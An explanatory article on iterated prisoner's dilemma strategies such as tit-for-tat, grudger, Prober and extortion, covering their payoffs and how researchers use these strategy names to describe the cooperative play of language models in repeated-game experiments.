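# Iterated prisoner's dilemma strategies as behavioural probes of language models

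## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a language model plays it

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and see each other's past moves, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher designed the one-round game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and economists and biologists have since made the repeated version their standard model of reciprocity.

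Researchers have recently had large language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma too. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. The researchers put the rules of the game in the prompt, read the model's move from its reply, and describe the resulting play with existing names from game theory: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move), and grudger (cooperate until the opponent defects once, then always defect). Some researchers also treat these names as descriptions of the model's character.

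### Payoffs, and a single round

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) takes its payoffs from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980 computer tournament, and many other experimenters use the same four numbers. The table shows the left player's points.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (reward, R) | 0 (sucker's payoff, S) |
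| Player defects | 5 (temptation, T) | 1 (punishment, P) |

The focal player's move comes first in a pair such as CD, so CD means that the focal player cooperates, the opponent defects, and the focal player gets 0.

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Because defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, game theorists call it the dominant strategy. But two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by both cooperating.

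The ranking T > R > P > S is enough to produce the dilemma. The repeated game also requires T + S < 2R, because otherwise a pair could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. With the standard payoffs, turn-taking averages 2.5 points a round and steady cooperation 3. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including a "harsh" prisoner's dilemma that violates this condition with a temptation payoff of 7. Turn-taking averages 3.5 points a round in that game, more than steady cooperation, so a lower cooperation rate doesn't necessarily mean that a player is less cooperative.

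### When the players know the last round

Suppose both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds. In round ten, their choices can't affect any later round, so each defects. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round nine can bring about cooperation in round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. By the same reasoning, called backward induction, they defect in round eight and in every earlier round.

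The backward induction argument requires stronger assumptions about the opponent the further back it goes. Defecting in the last round earns more points whatever the player believes about the opponent, but the argument justifies defecting in the first round only if the player can also expect the opponent to reason through every step in between. A programmed opponent may not reason this way. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points and always cooperating earns 30, while the best reply is to cooperate nine times and defect at the end, for 32.

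In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) paired five models with one another and with copies of themselves, and stated in the prompt that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round, including the last. GPT-5 defected in round ten of every game and never earlier, which matches only the first step of backward induction.

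Affonso found a split among somewhat newer models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds. (Affonso pooled several games and many opponents for these rates, and the newest models played each combination only once.) Cooperation in the last round could reflect either of two quite different dispositions. Affonso prefers the explanation that the Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, but concedes that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices.

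### When the end is uncertain

Now suppose that after each round another one follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. The players never know that a round is the last, so they cannot use backward induction. Whether cooperation yields a higher payoff than defection then depends on δ and on the opponent.

Take a grudger first. A player who always cooperates with it can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects gets 5 at once, but from then on the grudger defects for ever, and the best course left is to defect too, at 1 point a round. That comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

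3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Permanent defection earns the same points against tit-for-tat as against a grudger, so the 0.5 condition still applies. But tit-for-tat also lets a player defect once and then restore cooperation. The player gets 5 for defecting, then 0 for cooperating in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and both cooperate from then on. Only these two rounds differ from steady cooperation, and they bring 5 + 0δ instead of 3 + 3δ. Steady cooperation is at least as good when 3δ ≥ 2, that is, when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or about 0.67. Both conditions have to hold, so the threshold against tit-for-tat is the higher value, 0.67.

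Sustaining cooperation takes a longer future against tit-for-tat than against the grudger, because tit-for-tat forgives and an occasional defection therefore loses fewer points. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation earns 7.5 points against either opponent and permanent defection earns 6.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 7.8 against tit-for-tat. A player who maximises points should therefore cooperate with the grudger and defect against tit-for-tat every other round.

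Experimenters have chosen values across this range. Singh and colleagues ended their open-ended games with probability 0.05 after each round, so δ was 0.95 and a game lasted 20 rounds on average. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) stated a 70 per cent chance of another round in the prompt, though every game ran for thirty rounds. A δ of 0.7 is above both thresholds, but only slightly above the one for tit-for-tat. Against that strategy, cooperating throughout is worth 10 points and alternating about 9.8, so a model that occasionally defects under these conditions loses few points.

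Pal and colleagues varied the *stopping* probability w, which is 1 − δ, from 0.01 to 0.5. Llama 3.3 played like a grudger at every value. That is an equilibrium strategy even at w = 0.5, the grudger's exact threshold, meaning that no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. But Llama's play did not change with w, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4's. Sensible play at a given δ is weak evidence that a model has taken δ into account, and a change in play when δ changes is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed such a change, cooperating less in the first round and after mutual cooperation as w rose.

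### A strategy and a record of play

Singh and colleagues define a strategy as a rule that takes any history of both players' moves and returns a probability of cooperating. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a complete rule for a ten-round game has to cover 349,525 histories, counting the empty one before round one. A single game passes through only ten of them, so the record of play shows a tiny part of each player's strategy. If a model and its opponent both cooperate in all ten rounds, for example, the model's moves are equally consistent with always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grudger.

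One way to make the problem manageable is to consider only memory-one strategies, in which each move depends only on the previous round. Five numbers define such a strategy, written (p0; pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD). The first is the probability of cooperating in the opening round, and the other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

Pal and colleagues used a neutrally worded prompt to ask each model for its move fifty times in each of these five situations. GPT-4o always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and always defected in the other three situations, which gives the strategy (1; 1, 0, 0, 0). Once the opponent defects, the outcome is CD and the player responds with D. Every later outcome then begins with the player's own D, which leads to D again, so the player never returns to cooperation. This strategy is the grudger,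 written as a rule that remembers only one round.

The five numbers are enough to describe a strategy only if rounds before the most recent one do not matter, but sometimes they do. When Pal and colleagues showed the models two past rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the opponent had exploited it in the round before that, a pattern that no memory-one strategy can express.

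### One round of an experiment

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, worked with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, but later experimenters have largely kept their procedure. A program joins the rules, the history so far and a question into one prompt, and adds the answer to the history before the next round. In the version that Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube used, with a small open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, a round goes like this:

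1. The program writes the prompt. It contains the four payoffs in words, the 70 per cent chance of another round, both players' moves in the ten most recent rounds, and a request to think step by step about the opponent and about the model's own long-run interest.
2. The model generates its reasoning and closes with a line in a fixed format, "FINAL ACTION: Cooperate" or "FINAL ACTION: Defect".
3. The program finds that line and reads off one move. It works out the opponent's move from the opponent's rule and the earlier rounds only, so the two choices count as simultaneous.
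4. The program looks up the scores, adds the round to the history and writes the next prompt.

Experiments present the game differently. Pal and colleagues called the options L and R and asked for a single character with no explanation. Affonso drew a new pair of letters for every trial and shuffled the order of the options. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the options were blue and yellow, the game ran for 100 rounds, and the prompt cast the model as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. Wording like this can change how a model plays, sometimes drastically. The thresholds derived above apply to a player who maximises points. A model's points are only numbers in its prompt, so whether it plays to maximise them is an open question in each experiment.

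The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change during the game, so any adaptation comes from the growing history in the prompt. A language model that plays as a grudger rereads the old defection each round rather than remembering it. If the prompt includes only the last ten rounds, an opponent's defection in round 3 is no longer there by round 14. The model may still see a run of its own defections, but not what prompted them. The choice of window therefore partly determines which strategies a model can follow.

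A language model's answers may also vary from one run to the next. The model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software usually draws from them at random. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw can stray from the most likely option. Affonso used a temperature of 1.0. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) used 0.3 and ran a ten-round game thirty times for each condition. Low-randomness settings do not always remove the variation. Pal and colleagues used such settings and still saw Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperate in 21 of 50 trials after mutual defection. That makes pDD about 0.42, though with fifty trials the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.56. A single trial would have produced one C or D and could not have revealed the mixture. The variation compounds within a game, because a chance defection in round 2 becomes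 part of the history in every later prompt.

### The two jobs of a named strategy

In these experiments, a name like tit-for-tat can refer to a fixed, programmed opponent that the experimenter uses to test the model, or it can describe the model's own play.

Tit-for-tat can be written in a few lines of code. It specifies a move for every possible history and applies the same rule to every model, so the opponent's rule does not explain why two models fare differently against it. Affonso used thirteen such opponents for the prisoner's dilemma, then used the same vocabulary to describe the models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after the opponent had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after the opponent had defected, which Affonso classes as strict reciprocity, close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 83.6 and 0.3 per cent of those rounds respectively, and Affonso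 labelled it a "grudge-holder".

When applied to a language model, a strategy's name describes a pattern inferred from a limited number of partly random moves made under one family of prompts. This is easy to forget because the same name also describes the opponent's exact rule.

"Gemini 3 Flash is a grudge-holder" could mean only that a grudger would have made most of the same moves in these particular games. It could also describe a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of situations. The model might, for example, refuse to forgive a new opponent, or refuse to forgive under differently worded rules. Affonso makes the broader claim that such dispositions determine the cooperative outcome of every economic interaction the models mediate. The recorded moves bear directly on the first of these claims, but each of the others needs its own evidence.

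## Always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and grudger

Most labels that researchers give to a model's play come from four strategies. The table shows each strategy's one-sentence rule and the disposition people usually read into it, along with the memory-one vectors (p0; pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) that Pal and colleagues list.

| Strategy | Rule | Vector | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) | Unconditional kindness |
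| Always defect | Defect in every round | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) | Selfishness or distrust |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) | Reciprocity |
| Grudger | Cooperate until the opponent defects once, then always defect | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | Unforgivingness |

Tit-for-tat has a 1 after CC and DC, when the opponent has just cooperated, and a 0 after CD and DD. Always cooperate has a 1 in every position, and always defect has a 0. Singh and colleagues call these two "memoryless", since a player can follow either one without looking at the history. The grudger's vector approximates its rule, because the rule depends on the whole game.

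### Scores over ten rounds

With the standard payoffs, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each over ten rounds. A player who always cooperates loses 0 to 50 against one who always defects. Against the same opponent, tit-for-tat cooperates only in the first round, so it gets 0 points there and 1 in each of the other nine, losing 9 to 14. The table gives the row player's points for every pairing.

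| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Grudger | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

The rows for tit-for-tat and grudger are identical because the two play differently only against an opponent who defects and later cooperates, and none of these opponents does that. Over all four games, tit-for-tat and grudger total 99 points each, always cooperate 90 and always defect 88. But the ranking depends on who else is playing. If a second player who always cooperates replaces the grudger, always defect comes first with 124 points, ahead of tit-for-tat's 99.

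Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner. The gap between their scores changes only when one player defects and the other cooperates, which gains the defector 5 points on the cooperator. The final gap is therefore 5 times the difference between their numbers of defections. Every defection by tit-for-tat copies one that its partner made a round earlier, so tit-for-tat can't defect more often than its partner. It finishes level, or exactly 5 points behind if the partner defects in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond. Always defect, by contrast, can't be outscored by any partner, yet it has the lowest total in the table.

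### Other explanations for the same moves

The readings in the first table are natural, but other kinds of player would make the same moves.

In the main experiments by Pal and colleagues, L was always the cooperative option, so a model with a habit of answering L would appear to play always cooperate. Llama 3.3 chose L in 249 of 250 trials of a variant in which its own points depended only on the other player's move and choosing L gave the other player 10 points. This variant is not a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating doesn't lower the player's own score. A kind player would choose L here, but so might a player with no preference who names the first option listed. When cooperating lowered its score by two points, however, Llama chose L in only 13 of 50 trials after the other player had exploited it, so a fixed habit can't explain its play in general. Affonso's method of drawing new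 letters for every trial guards against mistaking a preference for a letter for cooperation.

A selfish player may also have good reason to cooperate every time. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives constant cooperation as the best strategy against tit-for-tat, which is easy to recognise and predict. With the standard payoffs, this holds if the continuation probability is at least 0.67. A player who recognises tit-for-tat and wants only points will then make the same moves as an unconditional cooperator, and the two can be told apart only if the opponent changes.

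Always defect is usually read as either selfishness or distrust. A selfish player defects to get 5 instead of 3 from a cooperator, while a distrustful player defects to get 1 instead of 0 from a defector. Defection can also come from an explicit calculation about the opponent and the time left. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models explain each move in tournaments against programmed strategies. In one game, with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, a Gemini model defected in round four. It reasoned that few rounds were likely to remain and that the opponent, which had "defected twice and cooperated once", would probably defect again.

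The opponent was in fact generous tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates first and defects only in reply to a defection, so its two defections must have been replies to the model's own defections in rounds one and two. The model's stated reasoning was about this particular opponent, but it treated retaliation as hostility. A count of the model's moves would show three or four defections, but not the reasoning behind them or the mistake in it.

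A language model that plays tit-for-tat may be imitating its opponent rather than reciprocating. The strategy copies the opponent's latest move, so a model could follow it by repeating that move from the prompt, regardless of what the move means. In *Nicer Than Humans*, an early experiment with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) measured "emulative" play (copying the opponent's last move) separately from "retaliatory" play (defecting straight after an unprovoked defection). Tit-for-tat gets the maximum score on both, so these measures don't distinguish reciprocity from imitation. Giving the two players different letters for cooperation could separate them, because a model that copies letters would then stop playing tit-for-tat, while one that responds to what the moves do would continue.

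A player that follows the grudger's rule may be resentful, or one defection may have convinced it that more will follow. Pal and colleagues recount Akata and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 cooperated at first and refused to cooperate again after a single defection, but was willing to resume when the prompt said that the opponent could make mistakes. This fits the second explanation better, because the possibility of mistakes gives a player reason to discount a defection as evidence about its opponent, but would not sway one that refused to forgive on principle. The result shows only that a grudger label can depend on what the model has been told about its opponent.

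### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, and his explanation of why it won supplied much of the vocabulary for describing a strategy's character. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presents the first tournament as a "primer" on how to play the repeated game well. Axelrod invited entrants, mostly experts in game theory, to submit programs, and received fourteen. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points, regardless of how many games they won. Constant mutual cooperation would give each player 600 points a game, and constant mutual defection 200. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a game, and the runner-up averaged 500.

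Axelrod then told prospective entrants the results of the first tournament and ran a second with 63 programs, including the random one. Tit-for-tat won again. This time entrants did not know when a game would end. The rules gave a 0.00346 chance of stopping after each move, but Axelrod drew five game lengths beforehand and used them for every pair.

Tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament depended partly on chance. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random draws. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat that can break out of mutual defection, won another 31 per cent. The field was also highly cooperative, with the original top fifteen cooperating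 in 80 to 95 per cent of their rounds in the reruns. After adding newer strategies, Knight and colleagues concluded that the original field had especially favoured tit-for-tat.

Tit-for-tat's success also depended on the scoring rule. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-ranked the programs in the first tournament by games won. Tit-for-tat came last with none, because it can never outscore its opponent in a game. They also calculated what would have happened if the fifteen programs had first played in three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the finals, while two other programs won 30 and 25 per cent.

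Those two probably did better because they defected in the last two rounds. Each beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, which is the result if both players cooperate for 198 rounds and one then defects twice (594 + 5 + 1 against 594 + 0 + 1). The programs could do this because the first tournament had a known last round. In the full tournament, the five-point margin mattered less than results against the weaker entries, but it was enough to decide a final between cooperative programs.

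These results make playing like tit-for-tat weaker evidence that a model plays well. Tit-for-tat did well on total points against a particular set of mostly cooperative opponents, with a particular payoff table.

### Nice, provocable, forgiving and clear

Axelrod explained tit-for-tat's success by a handful of properties. The four that researchers most often apply to language models are these:

- A *nice* strategy is never the first to defect.
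- A *provocable*, or retaliatory, strategy answers a defection with a defection.
- A *forgiving* strategy can return to cooperation after the opponent has defected.
- A *clear* strategy is one that the other player can easily work out.

Rapoport and colleagues quote Axelrod as saying that niceness keeps a player out of unnecessary trouble, retaliation discourages further defection, forgiveness helps restore cooperation, and clarity lets the other player see that cooperating is worthwhile.

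Tit-for-tat is nice, provocable, forgiving and clear. Always cooperate is nice, forgiving and clear but not provocable, so it can lose 0 to 50. Always defect is clear but has none of the other three properties. The grudger is nice and provocable but not forgiving, and its clarity is of little use because an opponent can discover the trigger only by defecting, when it is already too late to restore cooperation.

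Axelrod used words like "forgiving", which ordinarily describe motives, to describe what short programs do. The working part of the Fortran code for tit-for-tat, which Knight and colleagues reprint, is a single assignment that sets the program's move to the opponent's previous move. Such a program can be "forgiving" in Axelrod's sense without any tendency to forgive in the human sense.

Technical definitions of forgiveness also vary between papers. Singh and colleagues count a defection as forgiven if the player cooperates in the next round. Tit-for-tat never does that, so it scores zero on their measure, the same as a grudger, even though Axelrod held it up as a model of forgiveness. Fontana and colleagues also count the times when an opponent tries to make peace by cooperating and the player keeps defecting. A grudger does this and tit-for-tat doesn't, so their measure can capture the difference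 Axelrod had in mind.

### Near relatives

Two more strategies follow mostly the same rules as tit-for-tat and the grudger. *Win-stay lose-shift*, with the vector (1; 1, 0, 0, 1), repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. *Forgiver*, or "Firm but Fair", has the vector (1; 1, 0, 1, 1). It defects once after the opponent exploits it, then cooperates again whatever the opponent did in the meantime.

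In their memory-one forms, all four strategies cooperate in the first round, cooperate after CC and defect after CD. They differ only in what they do after *their own* defection:

| | Defect after DC | Cooperate after DC |
|---|---|---|
| Defect after DD | Grudger | Tit-for-tat |
| Cooperate after DD | Win-stay lose-shift | Forgiver |

Researchers' labels for these strategies, such as "unforgiving" or "reciprocal", therefore depend on two of the five numbers. GPT-4o's grudger vector, for example, differs only in these two numbers from the Forgiver vector that Pal and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4. A game in which the model never defects provides no evidence about either number.

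Cooperating after mutual defection can restore cooperation, but it loses points if the opponent keeps defecting. Against always defect, Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift both alternate between cooperating and defecting. Over ten rounds, each scores 5 points to the opponent's 30, while tit-for-tat scores 9 to the opponent's 14.

*Generous tit-for-tat*, (1; 1, q, 1, q), takes a smaller risk. It plays tit-for-tat, except that it cooperates after an opponent's defection with a small probability q, which Payne and Alloui-Cros set at 0.1. With that value, it scores an average of 8.1 against always defect, which scores 17.6.

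*Suspicious tit-for-tat*, (0; 1, 0, 1, 0), differs from tit-for-tat only in its opening defection, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as a test of the opponent. That move lowers both players' scores. Two suspicious players copy each other's defection for the whole game and get 10 points each over ten rounds, while a suspicious player and an ordinary tit-for-tat player take turns defecting and get 25 each. Because only the first move differs, a single game provides just one observation of the wariness the label suggests.

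The same strategy name can refer to different rules in different papers, so comparing results requires checking the rules too. Pal and colleagues use "tit-for-two-tats" for a strategy that defects only after two defections in a row, while Payne and Alloui-Cros use it for one that opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate to test whether the opponent will retaliate.

### One mistaken defection

If neither player makes a mistake, two copies of always cooperate, tit-for-tat or grudger will cooperate for the whole game. The table shows how two copies of each strategy play from the round in which one player defects by accident, with that player's move written first.

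| Two copies of | Slip | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | DC | CC | CC | CC |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Grudger (whole game) | DC | CD | DD | DD |
| Grudger (memory-one) | DC | DD | DD | DD |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC |
| Forgiver | DC | CD | DC | CD |

After one tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the two take turns retaliating, with one defecting and the other cooperating in each round. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end the cycle. If the player due to retaliate cooperates instead, both return to cooperation, but if the player due to cooperate defects, they get stuck in mutual defection. With generous tit-for-tat at q = 0.1, players skip each retaliation with probability 0.1, so cooperation returns after ten rounds on average.

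Two win-stay lose-shift players recover from an accidental defection in two rounds. The player who slipped earned 5 and so repeats the defection, while the other earned 0 and switches to it. Both then earn 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes. Each player is reacting to its own last payoff, not forgiving the other. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that, when players move simultaneously, win-stay lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if errors are rare enough and the benefit of cooperation is large enough compared with its cost. Against a player who always cooperates, a win-stay lose-shift player who defects once by accident earns 5 and keeps defecting.

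In the simultaneous game, which Pal and colleagues used, Forgiver gets caught in the same cycle as tit-for-tat. Two Forgivers need a second mistake, by either player, to recover. If that mistake leaves both defecting, both cooperate in the next round. Forgiver earned its reputation in the alternating game, where players take turns to move. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) found that two Forgivers there recover from a mistake within three rounds, while win-stay lose-shift does not recover.

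### Two versions of grudger

Neither pair of grudgers in the table recovers by itself, but the two versions of the strategy differ one round after the slip. With whole-game memory, the player who slipped goes back to cooperating because the opponent has not defected. With memory of only the last round, that player defects because the last outcome was DC, and this version cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. It therefore responds to its own mistake as it would to the opponent's.

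This also means that the memory-one grudger can be brought back to cooperation. If two of them are stuck in mutual defection and both cooperate by accident in the same round, the outcome is CC and they continue to cooperate. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, this happens only about once in 10,000 rounds. Two grudgers that remember the whole game would defect again after the same double accident, because the old defections still count. Zagorsky and colleagues write that this version has "no possibility of returning to cooperation".

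The difference is larger against a player who always cooperates and never slips. If the grudger makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its moves, the version with whole-game memory cooperates in 99 per cent of rounds, because the opponent never defects. The memory-one grudger keeps defecting after its first slip until a second slip produces CC again, then cooperates until the next one. Since slips in either direction are equally likely, it defects in about half the rounds of a long game, and an observer who saw only the moves would be unlikely to see a grudge in them.

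Fontana and colleagues define the grudger as remembering the whole game, while Pal and colleagues use a memory-one version that responds only to the last round. Prompts that show only one round cannot distinguish the two, but Pal and colleagues also used prompts that show two. GPT-4o had the grudger vector, but in the two-round prompts it cooperated after mutual cooperation even if the opponent had defected in the round before. A grudger with whole-game memory would have defected. Claude Sonnet 4, which appeared to be a Forgiver, did defect after mutual cooperation if the opponent had exploited it in the round before.

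## What makes a strategy exploitative

Unlike "tit-for-tat" or "always defect", "exploitative" does not name a rule. Researchers use it for at least four different things:

- defecting against an opponent who will cooperate regardless
- testing whether an opponent retaliates, and taking advantage if it does not
- *extortion*, which ties the two scores together so that the player gains a fixed multiple of whatever the opponent gains
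- being a *rival*, a strategy that never earns less than its opponent.

A strategy can fit one of these descriptions but not the others, so calling a model exploitative is not very informative unless the author says which description applies.

### Defecting against a cooperator

Always defect exploits always cooperate in the plainest sense, winning 50–0, but a single DC outcome (one player defects while the other cooperates) is not enough to show exploitation. Two tit-for-tat players caught in a cycle of retaliation also produce DC outcomes, and neither comes out ahead.

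Pal and colleagues describe DC as the outcome in which a model has exploited the other player. When their prompt reported this outcome, GPT-4o never cooperated in the next round and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so once in fifty trials, while Llama 3.3 cooperated 49 times. They write that Gemini and GPT-4o "show no remorse", but neither model had defected; the prompt only told it that it had. In a real game, GPT-4o's strategy of (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) never defects first, so it would never exploit a player who always cooperates. Gemini's would, because it defected in 9 of 50 opening rounds. Together with its responses to DC, this implies that it would defect from the start in nearly one game in five and rarely stop.

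A model can also be called exploitative without taking advantage of an opponent who always cooperates. Pal and colleagues report that Fontana and colleagues found Llama 3 more exploitative than other models except against such an opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that Gemini models exploited "cooperative opponents", but the ten programmed strategies in their study did not include always cooperate.

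### Testing for weakness

A player usually can't know in advance whether an opponent will tolerate defection, but it can defect once and see. David Gladstein's Tester, an entry in Axelrod's second tournament, does this. In the version in the Axelrod library, a Python collection of strategies, Tester defects in the first round. If the opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates once as an "apology" and then plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defects as often as a preset limit allows. Detective, from the same library, starts by cooperating, defecting, and then cooperating twice. If the opponent has defected by then, Detective switches to tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defects for the rest of the game.

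Strategies like these cooperate with opponents who retaliate and exploit those who don't. Recognising one therefore takes games against both kinds of opponent.

The best-known name for such a strategy is Prober, but at least three different rules go by that name:

- In the Axelrod library, Prober opens with D, C, C. It then defects for ever if the opponent cooperated in rounds two and three, and otherwise plays tit-for-tat.
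- In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Prober opens with C, D, C. It then plays tit-for-tat if the opponent kept cooperating, and defects for ever if the opponent retaliated.
- In UBC's *blockly tutorial*, a University of British Columbia guide to building strategies, Prober opens with D, C, C. It then cooperates for ever if the opponent defected in round two and cooperated in round three, and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. The Axelrod library calls this rule Prober 2.

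The table shows what each rule scores over ten rounds with the standard payoffs, with Prober's points first.

| Opponent | Axelrod library | Payne and Alloui-Cros | UBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 46–6 | 32–27 | 32–27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29–29 | 19–14 | 29–29 |

The library's Prober exploits the unconditional cooperator and settles into cooperation with tit-for-tat. Payne and Alloui-Cros's version defects only once against the unconditional cooperator, but ends up in permanent mutual defection with tit-for-tat.

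A model that always cooperates would therefore score 6 points against one Prober and 27 against another, so two studies may report different results against Prober even if their models behaved identically. A model that "plays like Prober" exploits opponents who don't retaliate if the term follows the library's definition, but punishes those who do if it follows Payne and Alloui-Cros's. Readers can compare such results only if each paper gives Prober's full rule, as Payne and Alloui-Cros do.

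### Extortion

Always defect gives an opponent no reason to cooperate. A more profitable strategy against an opponent who adapts would make cooperation worth its while, but keep most of the gain. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a memory-one strategy can do this. Measuring each player's gain from the mutual-defection payoff of 1, an extortioner enforces

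own average payoff − 1 = k × (opponent's average payoff − 1),

where k, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. If k is 3, the extortioner gains three points for every one the opponent gains.

Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, but a shorter argument also works. After each round, the expected change in the player's cooperation is its probability of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if it has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so these changes cannot add up to more than 1 in either direction. Their average therefore approaches zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

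Now choose the strategy so that the change after each outcome is proportional to

(own payoff − 1) − k × (opponent's payoff − 1).

If the changes average zero, this quantity must average zero too, and that is the extortion relation. For k = 3, dividing by 26 gives these probabilities:

| Last outcome | Own payoff − 1 | Opponent's payoff − 1 | Own − 3 × opponent's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
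| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by any number that is at least 13 would also work, because it keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson's vector, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), leaves out the opening move, which doesn't affect the relation in an endless game.

Against an opponent who always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. Let x be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. In the long run it must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, so

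x × 2/13 = (1 − x) × 7/26,

which gives x = 7/11, or about 64 per cent. The extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73 points a round and the cooperator 3 × 7/11 = 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

The cooperator has no better reply. Always defecting would earn it only 1 point a round, and any change that raises its score raises the extortioner's by three times as much. Press and Dyson show that both scores are highest when the opponent cooperates fully. As k grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 and the opponent's falls towards 1, which gradually removes the opponent's incentive to cooperate. When k = 1, the two scores are equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this.

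Exploitation can therefore occur at a cooperation rate of 64 per cent, but that rate alone doesn't establish it. Tit-for-tat also cooperates in 64 per cent of rounds against an opponent who cooperates at random at that rate, yet both players earn about 2.5 points a round. The extortioner's cooperation rate also depends heavily on its partner. Against tit-for-tat, the two players' average payoffs must be equal in the long run, and the extortion relation allows this only when both averages are 1, so the pair ends in permanent mutual defection.

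Scores against always cooperate don't identify an extortioner either, because a player who defected at random in four rounds out of eleven would get the same scores. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the definition requires a precise algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four outcomes, so calling a player an extortioner requires evidence of how it plays after all four. Scores from short games can also be misleading. Over ten rounds against always cooperate, the k = 3 strategy wins by about 40 to 15 if it opens with defection and 36 to 22 if it opens with cooperation, and neither result is close to a three-to-one split of the gains.

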